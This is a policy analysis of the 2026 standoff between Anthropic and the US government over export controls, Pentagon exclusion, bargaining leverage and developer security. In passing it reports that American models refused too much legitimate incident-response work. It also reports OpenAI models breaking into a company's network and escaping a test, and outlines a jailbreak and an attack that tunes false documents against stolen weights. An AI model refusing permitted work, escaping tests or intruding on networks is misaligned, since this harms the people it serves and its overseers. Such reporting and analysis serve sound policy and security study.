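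The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive had not told it to cut off. Other Claude models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses which had built the withdrawn models into their work had to stop mid-task, but they give no figure for the time or money lost.

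Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It warned that withdrawing models over such narrow failures would halt almost all new releases if the government treated every developer the same way. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with fair and clear procedures.

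The department had given no official explanation by 18 June, but in its letter to Anthropic it cited powers over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. Officials had considered export controls earlier that spring because they were worried about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos, but they held off when Anthropic revoked that access. According to Tech Policy Press, officials suspect that users in China could use advanced American models against critical US infrastructure. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible", InfoQ reported.

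Even if that suspicion was sound, a rule based on nationality was a poor way to deal with a jailbreak. It did not prevent American criminals from using the same technique, and it barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have helped fix the vulnerability, from using the model.

#### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June more than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the administration to lift the restrictions. According to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026), they argued that defenders needed the models to find and fix flaws while other AI tools were helping attackers. They also said that rival models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, had abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

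These two points are in tension. If Kimi was nearly as good, the controls protected very little, but defenders could also have managed with Kimi. Joshua Saxe, one of the signatories, was more careful. He thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding bugs, but only "an incremental advance" on models already open to the public. On his view, the controls deprived defenders of a modest advantage while barely protecting the public.

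Tests published in July suggest that the gap was larger than the signatories thought, at least for turning a flaw into a working attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, assessed Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 recent vulnerabilities in a component of web browsers. The most capable closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, did so on about 20. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

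The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results indicate what a hacker might do after getting past them. That is a good reason to take jailbreaks seriously, but the one Amazon found seems to have been minor. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had reviewed the same evidence and could have contradicted it.

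#### The House letter and the restoration

On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked what risk he saw in leaving the models online, what analysis officials had done beforehand, and whether the models could do anything other AI tools could not. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) quotes their question about what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing between advanced models. OpenAI had a model with similar hacking abilities and, without an answer, could not tell whether it would be restricted next.

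On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The same day, after talks with the administration, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6. The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 went back online worldwide on 1 July.

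By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. It said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

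#### The senators' letter of August

On 3 August Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and the White House chief of staff. In the letter, published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), they accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns but objected to the secrecy and unpredictability of its decisions. They argued that customers and allies will avoid using a model for important work if they cannot predict whether it will suddenly become unavailable, and that developers may then delay releases or move resources away from their most advanced models.

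Most of the senators' nine questions were about procedure. They asked what the standards were for restricting a model, which officials were responsible, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and what legal authority it had to informally demand that a developer change its model. Another question was whether the administration's actions against Anthropic and OpenAI could push users towards Chinese models.

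The senators wanted Congress to replace this improvisation with a law. CFR reached a similar conclusion from the Fable 5 ban, arguing that without legislation the government has few tools besides export controls and supply chain rules that Congress wrote for other purposes. This argument holds even if the June order did no lasting commercial harm, because companies still need to know which rules to follow.

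### Customers and trust

In March, industry groups had pointed to the commercial danger of the Defense Department's designation. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Nvidia and Amazon, told the department that emergency powers are for "genuine emergencies", not contract disputes. The trade association CCIA warned of "a ripple of uncertainty" across the industry.

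Some Republicans shared the worry about competitiveness. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* quotes Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the Armed Services Committee, as saying that the country must not fall behind its adversaries in AI. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the government to be able to use all the leading American companies, "from Nvidia to Anthropic". Senator Mike Rounds wanted the industry to keep growing but would not discuss the designation until he had received a full briefing. None of the three directly criticised Hegseth or said that excluding an AI company was a mistake.

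Payment data show no sign that customers are leaving Anthropic in large numbers. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks which AI developers its American business customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4 percent of them paid Anthropic in April, the month after the designation, putting it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* puts the figure at 43.5 percent in July, after the export controls. StrictlyVC reported that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thought the June dispute might even help Anthropic because it seemed to confirm how powerful Mythos was.

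Anthropic lost some business. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups in one investor's portfolio were replacing Claude in their defence work. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* reports that the General Services Administration ended its government-wide agreement with the company and removed it from a major purchasing schedule.

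The restriction on Fable also slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth then recovered, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. In that report, Kharazian also blames Fable's slow uptake on data-retention rules imposed by the administration. The administration may not be solely responsible, because Anthropic described a 30-day retention rule in its 12 June statement as a safeguard it had chosen itself.

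Anthropic had predicted much worse. Krishna Rao, its finance chief, told the court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from defence-related work might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. His larger estimate, of billions across the whole business, allowed for customers reading the government's measures as broadly as possible. The sales figures don't prove Rao wrong, because Judge Lin blocked the section 3252 designation within weeks, so customers never faced all the measures for long.

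Ramp's figures also cover only American businesses, while the June order was directed at foreigners. Lost trust abroad is harder to measure. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Yet a government that stops trusting Anthropic may still buy from another American company. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence.

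Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of GPS. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If governments react to AI controls in the same way, the effects will take years to appear and cannot be judged from this year's sales. The long-term loss of trust is a prediction, though GPS is a good precedent for it.

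### Whether China gained

Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, noted that the US government had designated no Chinese AI company a supply chain risk. She argued that the exclusion therefore made American AI riskier for defence contractors relative to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Her complaint about the government's priorities is fair, but it is doubtful that contractors would switch to Chinese models. Those who spoke to Reuters in March were considering OpenAI, Google or xAI.

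The June order gave Chinese developers a stronger selling point, because no government can remotely withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised this advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say the timing was no coincidence. The advertising was clearly a response to the order, but training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai must have developed GLM-5.2 beforehand.

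The five senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory, which they did not name, had roughly doubled after the order. They may have meant Z.ai, whose shares rose more than 30 percent on the following Monday. Gordon reports that Z.ai's shares had by then gained over 800 percent since January, so investors had many other reasons to buy them.

Usage figures look more worrying. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5 percent of the traffic. Quartz (2026) reported that from 8 February 2026 they accounted for more than 30 percent of American companies' use every week. That period began before Hegseth excluded Anthropic and four months before the export controls. By late July the share was roughly 60 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese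 AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

The June order may have contributed to the later rise, but price is a simpler explanation for most of the trend. According to Gordon, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Token counts also exaggerate the commercial shift, because a company can send a lot of routine text to a cheap model and still spend most of its money on Claude. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that many companies adapt free open models to their own specialised data and do not use frontier models for all of their work. China has gained users in 2026, but these figures cannot separate the effect of Washington's actions from that of lower prices.

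### Demanding both security and access

Keeping American models available does not help the United States much if China can steal them. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China in April that Beijing had a growing motive to steal them. The best models were starting to give their users an advantage in cyber operations, Lohn said, and their developers held lists of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities. Lohn added that because outsiders could not try Mythos, China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. A limited release therefore makes theft more tempting, so lawmakers who want agencies and trusted companies to use such a model have more reason to ask how its developer protects it.

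Tighter security and continued access are compatible because they mostly affect different people. Guarding the weights keeps out thieves, and checking customers' identities keeps out hostile users, but neither stops the Air Force from using Claude. In the same letter, Gottheimer opposed Claude's exclusion and questioned Anthropic about its leaks. Gillibrand signed the August letter about access, and two months later she and Banks proposed the security-reporting bill. Better security can also preserve access. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality in June, it could have obeyed the order without cutting off the Americans among them.

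The two aims can still conflict over safeguards that make a model refuse requests. OpenAI models broke into another company's network in July, and the senators wrote that the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. The senators suggested that developers were being overcautious because the government's process was so opaque, but offered no evidence that the June order had caused those refusals. A member of Congress who wants both security and access has to decide who may use a model with fewer safeguards and how the developer should check those users' identities. Anthropic's partners have this kind of access to Mythos 5.

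## Who has leverage over whom

Gottheimer cited the military's need for Claude as a reason for Anthropic to answer to Congress, and Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum when his department had no other AI system in its classified cloud. Both acted as though dependence gave the government more leverage, although a buyer who cannot easily replace a supplier is usually in a weak position.

Depending on a supplier gives a customer good reason to make demands, but not the power to enforce them. A hospital that relies on one maker of a drug has good reason to ask how the maker runs its factory, but the maker can ignore the question if the hospital has nowhere else to go. The government has similar reasons to make demands, but unlike a hospital, it can bar a supplier from contracts, restrict its exports or order it to deliver. Most of these powers would exist even if no agency had ever used Claude,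 as would Congress's power to issue a subpoena.

The government's dependence on a developer gives it a reason to make demands but usually makes them harder to enforce. Whether the government still has more leverage than the developer depends on how much harm it can do to the developer and whether the developer believes it will.

### A worked example

Suppose the government and a developer are negotiating over contract terms. If the talks fail, the government loses G, the cost of replacing the model and managing without it in the meantime. The developer loses D, mainly revenue and reputation. A deal avoids both losses, so it is worth G + D in total.

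If the two sides split that gain equally, each ends up (G + D)/2 better off than if the talks had failed. A deal on neutral terms would save the government all of G, so the government has to give back G − (G + D)/2, or (G − D)/2, through a higher price or terms that the developer prefers. If this amount is negative, the developer makes the concession.

If the talks fail, the government loses G and the developer loses D. In this example G is 10 and D is 4, which are illustrative numbers and not estimates of what the Defense Department or Anthropic stood to lose. The deal is worth 14, so each side's share is 7 and the government concedes 3. If the government can add a penalty of 12 for failed talks, the developer's loss rises to 16, the deal is worth 26 and each share is 13. The developer now concedes 3, although the government needs the model just as much as before.

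| Situation | Government's loss if talks fail | Developer's expected loss | Shift towards the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Certain penalty of 12 | 10 | 16 | −3 |
| Penalty of 12 with an even chance of happening | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Certain penalty of 12 that costs the government 6 to impose | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Second supplier ready, no penalty | 2 | 4 | −1 |

The government's threat to punish a developer works only if the developer believes it. Once talks have failed, carrying out the threat gains no further concessions from the developer and may be expensive for the government. Officials may still do it to warn other suppliers, or because they would look weak if they backed down from a public threat. A developer that expects a court to block the penalty will take the threat less seriously. If it puts the chance of the penalty at 50%, the government's advantage disappears.

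The government's own losses from carrying out the threat matter just as much. G already includes the cost of replacing the model. Punishing the developer can add to these losses by forcing contractors to rebuild products, cutting off access to the developer's later models and making other companies wary of government work. In the example, an extra loss of 6 halves the benefit of the penalty, so neither side concedes anything. A second supplier would have shifted the outcome from 3 to −1 without any threat.

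Anthropic's dispute fits parts of this model. The company had made major concessions before Hegseth threatened it. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, according to Judge Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). The department still wanted a deal after it had imposed the penalty. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he was "running out of time".

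The bargaining model predicts a deal, but the two sides did not reach one. It assumes that they can trade concessions in small amounts, as they could when negotiating a price. Anthropic said that giving up its last two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and a company that sees a limit that way cannot easily give up part of it. Hegseth wanted access for every lawful purpose, which left just as little room for compromise. Leverage can explain which side would have to give way to get a deal, but either side may prefer the losses from having no deal.

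### What a developer controls after delivery

A developer's leverage depends on what it can do to a customer who ignores its wishes. Anthropic could write limits into a contract, train Claude to refuse certain tasks, withhold new versions or stop helping, but it could not shut down or alter a copy of Claude running on a classified network. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that it could. In the California case, the Department of War's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

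Usage terms depend on the customer's willingness to obey them. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it would learn of a breach only from a contractor, an official or the press. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to the terms, so Anthropic might have to pursue a business partner over something the military had done. The terms still mattered because officials and contractors generally try to honor their contracts. The terms would be least reliable in an emergency, when a commander has the strongest reason to ignore them.

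A refusal trained into the model works without anyone's cooperation, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered when the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. However, the developer has to choose the refusal before delivery, so it cannot wait to learn of a particular raid before deciding whether to object. Lin also noted that the government had offered no evidence that the department's tests of each version would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced. The government also did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any wrongdoing.

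#### Holding back the next version

The best reply to this evidence is the D.C. Circuit majority's point that the military must keep adopting new versions. Anthropic can change what each version will do or refuse to supply it.

Losing access to new versions does put pressure on the department, but the pressure builds slowly. A copy of Claude installed in March can do the same work in June. By then the department has missed any improvements in newer versions, and its copy still has whatever weaknesses people have found in it. These disadvantages grow over months, which gives the department time to find another supplier.

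Rapid progress also helps the buyer. In September, Michael told reporters that the leading AI company changes "every month" and perhaps every week, Vincent reported. If so, an old Claude soon falls behind, but a rival's model may soon be good enough to replace it. Withholding the next version is therefore a powerful threat if a department has only one supplier, but fairly weak if it has three. Anthropic also cannot force a new version on anyone. The government did not dispute that it decides when to start using a new Claude.

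#### Ending support

When the department tests a model, Anthropic's staff respond to its feedback. A contractor that has built a product around Claude may also need their help to keep the product working or to move away from Claude. Trump seems to have understood that the agencies needed the company's cooperation. In his post of 27 February, he told Anthropic to "be helpful during this phase out period" or face "major civil and criminal consequences", a threat he had little reason to make if the agencies could manage without its help.

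Anthropic could have made the transition harder by doing only what its contracts required. Amodei had instead repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. These offers gave up a source of leverage, but they also made it harder for the government to argue that Anthropic was holding the military hostage.

### The comparison with Starlink

Ukraine's experience with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the natural comparison for fears that a company might stop a military operation. Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink since 2022. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that the company had refused an emergency request to activate service as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because Ukraine wanted to use it to attack the Russian fleet.

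SpaceX's refusal affected a particular attack because the company operates the satellites and decides where the service works. A Ukrainian unit may own its terminal, but the terminal is useless without a signal. By contrast, a copy of Claude on a classified network keeps working even if Anthropic objects to the next operation, though its objections can affect the contract and later versions.

A developer's leverage over a customer depends more on how the customer receives the model than on the fact that it is AI. Anthropic runs its commercial service itself, and in June it switched off two models for every customer in the world in response to the government's export controls. A military office that used Claude only through that service could be cut off by its provider, much like a Ukrainian unit with a Starlink terminal. An agency that receives its own copy of a model but keeps it in a commercial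 company's secure cloud also depends on the cloud provider.

The government can gain some control over a service that a company runs by paying for it. In June 2023 the Defense Department confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine. A contract can specify where the service must work and how much notice the provider must give before changing it. Yet if the provider breaks those terms, the service may stop long before a court can act. Owning a working copy of a model protects the customer against sudden withdrawal better than a contract does.

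### What the government can do to a developer

The contract gave the department little leverage, because even its full value of $200 million was small compared with Anthropic's commercial sales. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the D.C. Circuit case. The company was much more worried about its customers, and told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department by 50 to 100 percent.

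Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance is another source of pressure on the company. Losing it would shut Anthropic out of classified work for other agencies too, and getting it back could take a long time. But withdrawing the clearance while classified systems still ran Claude would have left the department without cleared Anthropic staff to help with the transition.

Exclusion reaches further, because it affects what other companies may buy. But government lawyers described a much narrower penalty in court than Hegseth had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* reports that they told the California court that, under the section 3252 designation, contractors could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for the department's national security systems, though the department might forbid that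 separately.

In terms of the worked example, Hegseth threatened a penalty of 12 but had legal authority only for a smaller one. A threat that exceeds an official's authority can still do damage before anyone corrects it. Technology trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" among their members. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

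The government won more from Anthropic with the June export controls than with the exclusion. The controls affected Anthropic's commercial customers everywhere, and within three weeks the company had promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and help with research. The Defense Department was already replacing Claude by then, so the department's dependence on Claude cannot explain this success. The government's demands were also easier to meet, because Anthropic could fix a weakness in its safeguards and share more information without abandoning either of its two limits on military use.

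#### The Defense Production Act threat

On 24 February Hegseth also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he warned that the department might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions.

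The threat to order Anthropic to supply Claude is the only major threat in the dispute that dependence would have strengthened. The more the military needed Claude, the easier it would have been to justify the order. Excluding Claude requires nearly the opposite finding, that using it creates a risk serious enough to remove it. Lin treated the two threats as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic might sabotage its model.

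A defender of Hegseth could answer that a product can be both essential and risky. A military that depends on a supplier it distrusts has good reason to seek either control over the supplier or a way to stop relying on it. This reasonably describes the problem with depending on one company, but it does not explain why an official who feared secret sabotage would want to force the suspected saboteur to keep working, since Anthropic's engineers would still have trained the next model.

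An order might have removed the contractual limits on the copies of Claude already in use. That would have given Hegseth much of what he wanted, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits. But the law's main purpose is to give defence orders priority over other orders. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations normally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms of sale.

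Forcing Anthropic to train a different Claude would have been harder still. The government would have had to specify which refusals to remove and then judge whether reluctant engineers had removed them properly. Hegseth chose to exclude the company three days later, so no court had to decide how far the law reached. The threat may have frightened Anthropic, but the company did not change its answer.

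### How the removal went

The speed of the removal is the best available evidence of how much the government needed Claude. Civilian agencies acted within days. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It decided to cut off Claude before finding out who needed it, so it either did not depend on Claude much or did not know that it did.

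The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, responded more disruptively. It told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's model, and it issued stop-work orders to the company. An order to leave a supplier can therefore interrupt an agency's work, in addition to the expense of a new licence.

The Defense Department had a much harder job removing Anthropic's products. Bot Mutiny reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted them gone "as soon as practical" but allowed exemptions and later moved the final deadline to 29 September.

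The department first had to find replacements. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that in April generals and combatant commanders, who direct US forces in a region or a type of operation, were calling small defence AI companies. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Hegseth had told Anthropic more than three months earlier that he had many other vendors to choose from, but the department had not yet finished the testing needed to replace Claude with their models.

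Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that the work on Palantir's platforms, including Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago". If he was right, the most prominent military use of Claude did not delay the end of the removal. Claude was also inside less visible systems, where officials and contractors had to find it before they could replace it.

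The department stopped using Anthropic's AI tools roughly a week after the second deadline, judging by the BBC report of 5 October reprinted in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Any exemptions that commanders obtained therefore cannot have lasted long, except possibly at the National Security Agency, which had reportedly been using Mythos since April. 정's account of the BBC report does not mention the agency.

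#### Cost and quality

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. He was not a neutral judge, because he had negotiated against Anthropic and written the case for excluding it. If the department had stopped installing new versions of Claude during the dispute, its users were comparing a current version of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude.

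A different official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not allow its users to build agents or connect a model to their email. The comparison shows that the software around a model can matter as much as the model itself, and that an office may lose much of the benefit of AI even when it has a good replacement model. It is weak evidence on whether Claude is better than ChatGPT.

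Michael did not say in these remarks how much the switch cost. Contractors had to find where their products used Claude and rebuild some of those products. The switch also required staff time and testing from the department and caused delays during a war with Iran. This disruption was large enough to give Anthropic real leverage in February, but the department could withstand it.

The timing of the ultimatum weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position. Hegseth issued it when the department had no second system in its classified cloud, then announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others nine weeks later. If he had waited for those companies' models to pass testing, he could have let the contract with Anthropic lapse with much less disruption to the military. Michael made a similar point in September, when he said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on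 one model", whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic.

### Designing systems so that models can be replaced

The department can reduce its dependence by changing its own software as well as by signing more suppliers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design in which commercial models do the analysis and the government owns the system that decides how to use that analysis. The government would keep control over which model gets a task, which version runs, what restrictions apply and who approves an action.

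In this design, the system first records where each piece of information came from. One or more commercial models then produce summaries or options in a common format, so that the rest of the software does not depend on how a particular model behaves. A government-owned layer chooses the model and switches to another if the first is unavailable or too uncertain. Other checks apply the military's rules and send the result to a person, who must approve any action with serious consequences. The system logs each step so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

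Version pinning and rollback would directly weaken a developer's leverage. Version pinning lets the buyer keep a chosen version until it decides to change, and rollback lets it return to an earlier one if an update causes trouble. The buyer also plans a fallback mode, such as using a weaker model or going back to manual work. Wei and Shu propose that procurement officials ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew its service.

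Wei and Shu did not build or test the system they propose, or estimate its cost. But the removal record supports their general point, because the department had to find Claude inside many products before it could finish removing it. A common format would have made some of the replacements easier, but the department would still have had to test the new model, rewrite prompts that suited Claude and retrain users.

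A backup must also be ready before it is needed. A contract with a second developer is of limited use if its model still needs months of security testing. The department would have to keep at least two models approved on the same network and regularly try the second on real tasks, and this costs money even when nothing goes wrong. In the worked example, cutting the government's loss from 10 to 2 turns a concession of 3 into a gain of 1, so the government could spend up to 4 on being able to switch and still come out no worse in the negotiation. It would also lose far less if the talks failed.

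Being able to replace models gives the department less protection against trained refusals. Wei and Shu want the state to control a model's "refusal logic", but a government-owned layer can add restrictions to a model but cannot remove those it was trained with. If Claude refuses a task, the layer can send it to ChatGPT or Grok. If they refuse too, the department would need a developer willing to change its model, or a model for which it has both the weights and the legal right to retrain them.

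## Whether a developer's security failures endanger its military users

Gottheimer assumed that a security failure at Anthropic weakens the military operations that use Claude. That is true only if the harm can spread from the company to the user. Anthropic cannot reach the machines that run Claude on a classified network, so a spy inside Anthropic's systems cannot reach them from there either. Some failures at the company can still affect the people who use that copy of Claude, while others cause harm elsewhere.

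Security engineers usually separate three kinds of failure. A system loses secrecy when outsiders learn or copy what its owner wanted to keep secret. It loses integrity when someone tampers with it so that it no longer does what its users expect. It loses availability when its users cannot use it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal of preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models", which covers secrecy and integrity.

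Gottheimer's fear that a rival would replicate Claude is about secrecy. If China copied the model an analyst uses, the analyst's copy would still work as well as before, but if someone sabotaged the model, the analyst might unknowingly act on wrong answers.

| Event | What it mainly damages | Effect on a copy already on a classified network | Effect on a later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a tool's code | Secrecy | None on the model; may reveal flaws in the tool, if the network runs it | Little |
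| Theft of model weights | Secrecy | The copy stays the same, but the thief can practise deceiving it | None, unless the thief can also change files |
| Distillation | Secrecy | None | None |
| Sabotage by an insider | Integrity | None after delivery | Can change how the model behaves |
| Misuse of a public model | The victims' own systems | None, unless the attackers target that network | None |
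| A model leaving its test | Whatever systems it reaches | None | Serious if it reaches training systems |
| Intrusion into business systems | Secrecy | None | Little, unless the intruder gets further |

A security failure at the developer is unlikely to make its model unavailable on a classified network, because an intruder would have no better connection to that network than the company has. Staff who use a model through an online service are more likely to lose access, because the provider might have to shut the service down during an attack.

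A security failure can also delay the next version of a model. OpenAI postponed some of its most advanced training after its models escaped a test in July, and Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks that summer. Military users would have waited longer for improvements, but the copies they already had would have kept working.

### Leaked code, stolen weights and distillation

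#### The Claude Code leak

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak that prompted Gottheimer's letter exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had uploaded the source code of Claude Code to NPM, a public site for sharing software, when it meant to publish only the finished program. Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub, another public site, and thousands of developers were analysing it, according to VentureBeat (2026).

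The files contained a harness, the software around a model that directs how it uses other tools and sets some limits on what it does. Part of Claude Code's usefulness comes from the harness, so a competitor could use the code to improve its own programming tool. The leak did not include the model's weights, so it only slightly supports the claim that the United States lost an edge, and any edge lost was in programming tools.

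Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, was more worried about attackers than competitors. He told Nolan that the leaked code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work and help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. This would matter on a classified network only if the network ran Claude Code or something built from it, and the attacker got a harmful file onto the network for the tool to read. Some defence developers told Reuters in March that they used Claude Code, but did not say on which networks. Customers already had the finished program on their computers, where a determined attacker could take it apart, so the leak saved such an attacker time but probably did not make new attacks possible.

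The leak is more useful as evidence of how carefully Anthropic controlled what it published. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in February 2025, and days before the second leak the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the usual checks. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. This account is hardly more reassuring, because it means the normal safeguards failed to catch the mistake.

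#### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights would have the effect Gottheimer feared. The thief could run the model without paying Anthropic, remove its safeguards through further training and keep using it after Anthropic discovered the theft. None of the incidents that members of Congress raised with the company in 2025 and 2026 involved stolen weights.

Theft of a model's weights could also harm military users without a breach of their network. If a foreign intelligence service had the weights of the model that American analysts use to summarise captured documents, it could test thousands of versions of a false document on its own computers, find the wording that most reliably misleads the model, and leave that version where American forces would collect it. The analysts' unaltered copy of the model would then produce a wrong summary. An attacker can attempt this through a commercial account,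 but Anthropic may notice the experiments and close the account.

This attack has practical limits. Claude Gov is trained differently from the commercial models, so a trick that works on a stolen commercial model might fail on Claude Gov. The attacker also has to guess what the analysts will ask. An analyst who reads the original document may catch the error, though the military uses Claude partly because analysts don't have time to read everything.

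In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort because, as it later explained, its exposure was growing faster than its defences and Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also cut the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, but it did not say how many accounts still had access, which makes the improvement hard for outsiders to judge. Finally, it blocked its computing clusters from sending data out by default. This makes theft harder because model weights are very large files, which a thief must transfer out of the network as well as find.

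#### Distillation

Distillation is the best-documented way Chinese companies have tried to copy Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the more than 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company Gottheimer named in his letter, therefore accounted for about 1 percent of the total.

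The laboratories concentrated on what Claude did best, such as writing software and using tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which produced material for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Banning accounts had limited effect because the laboratories bought access through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

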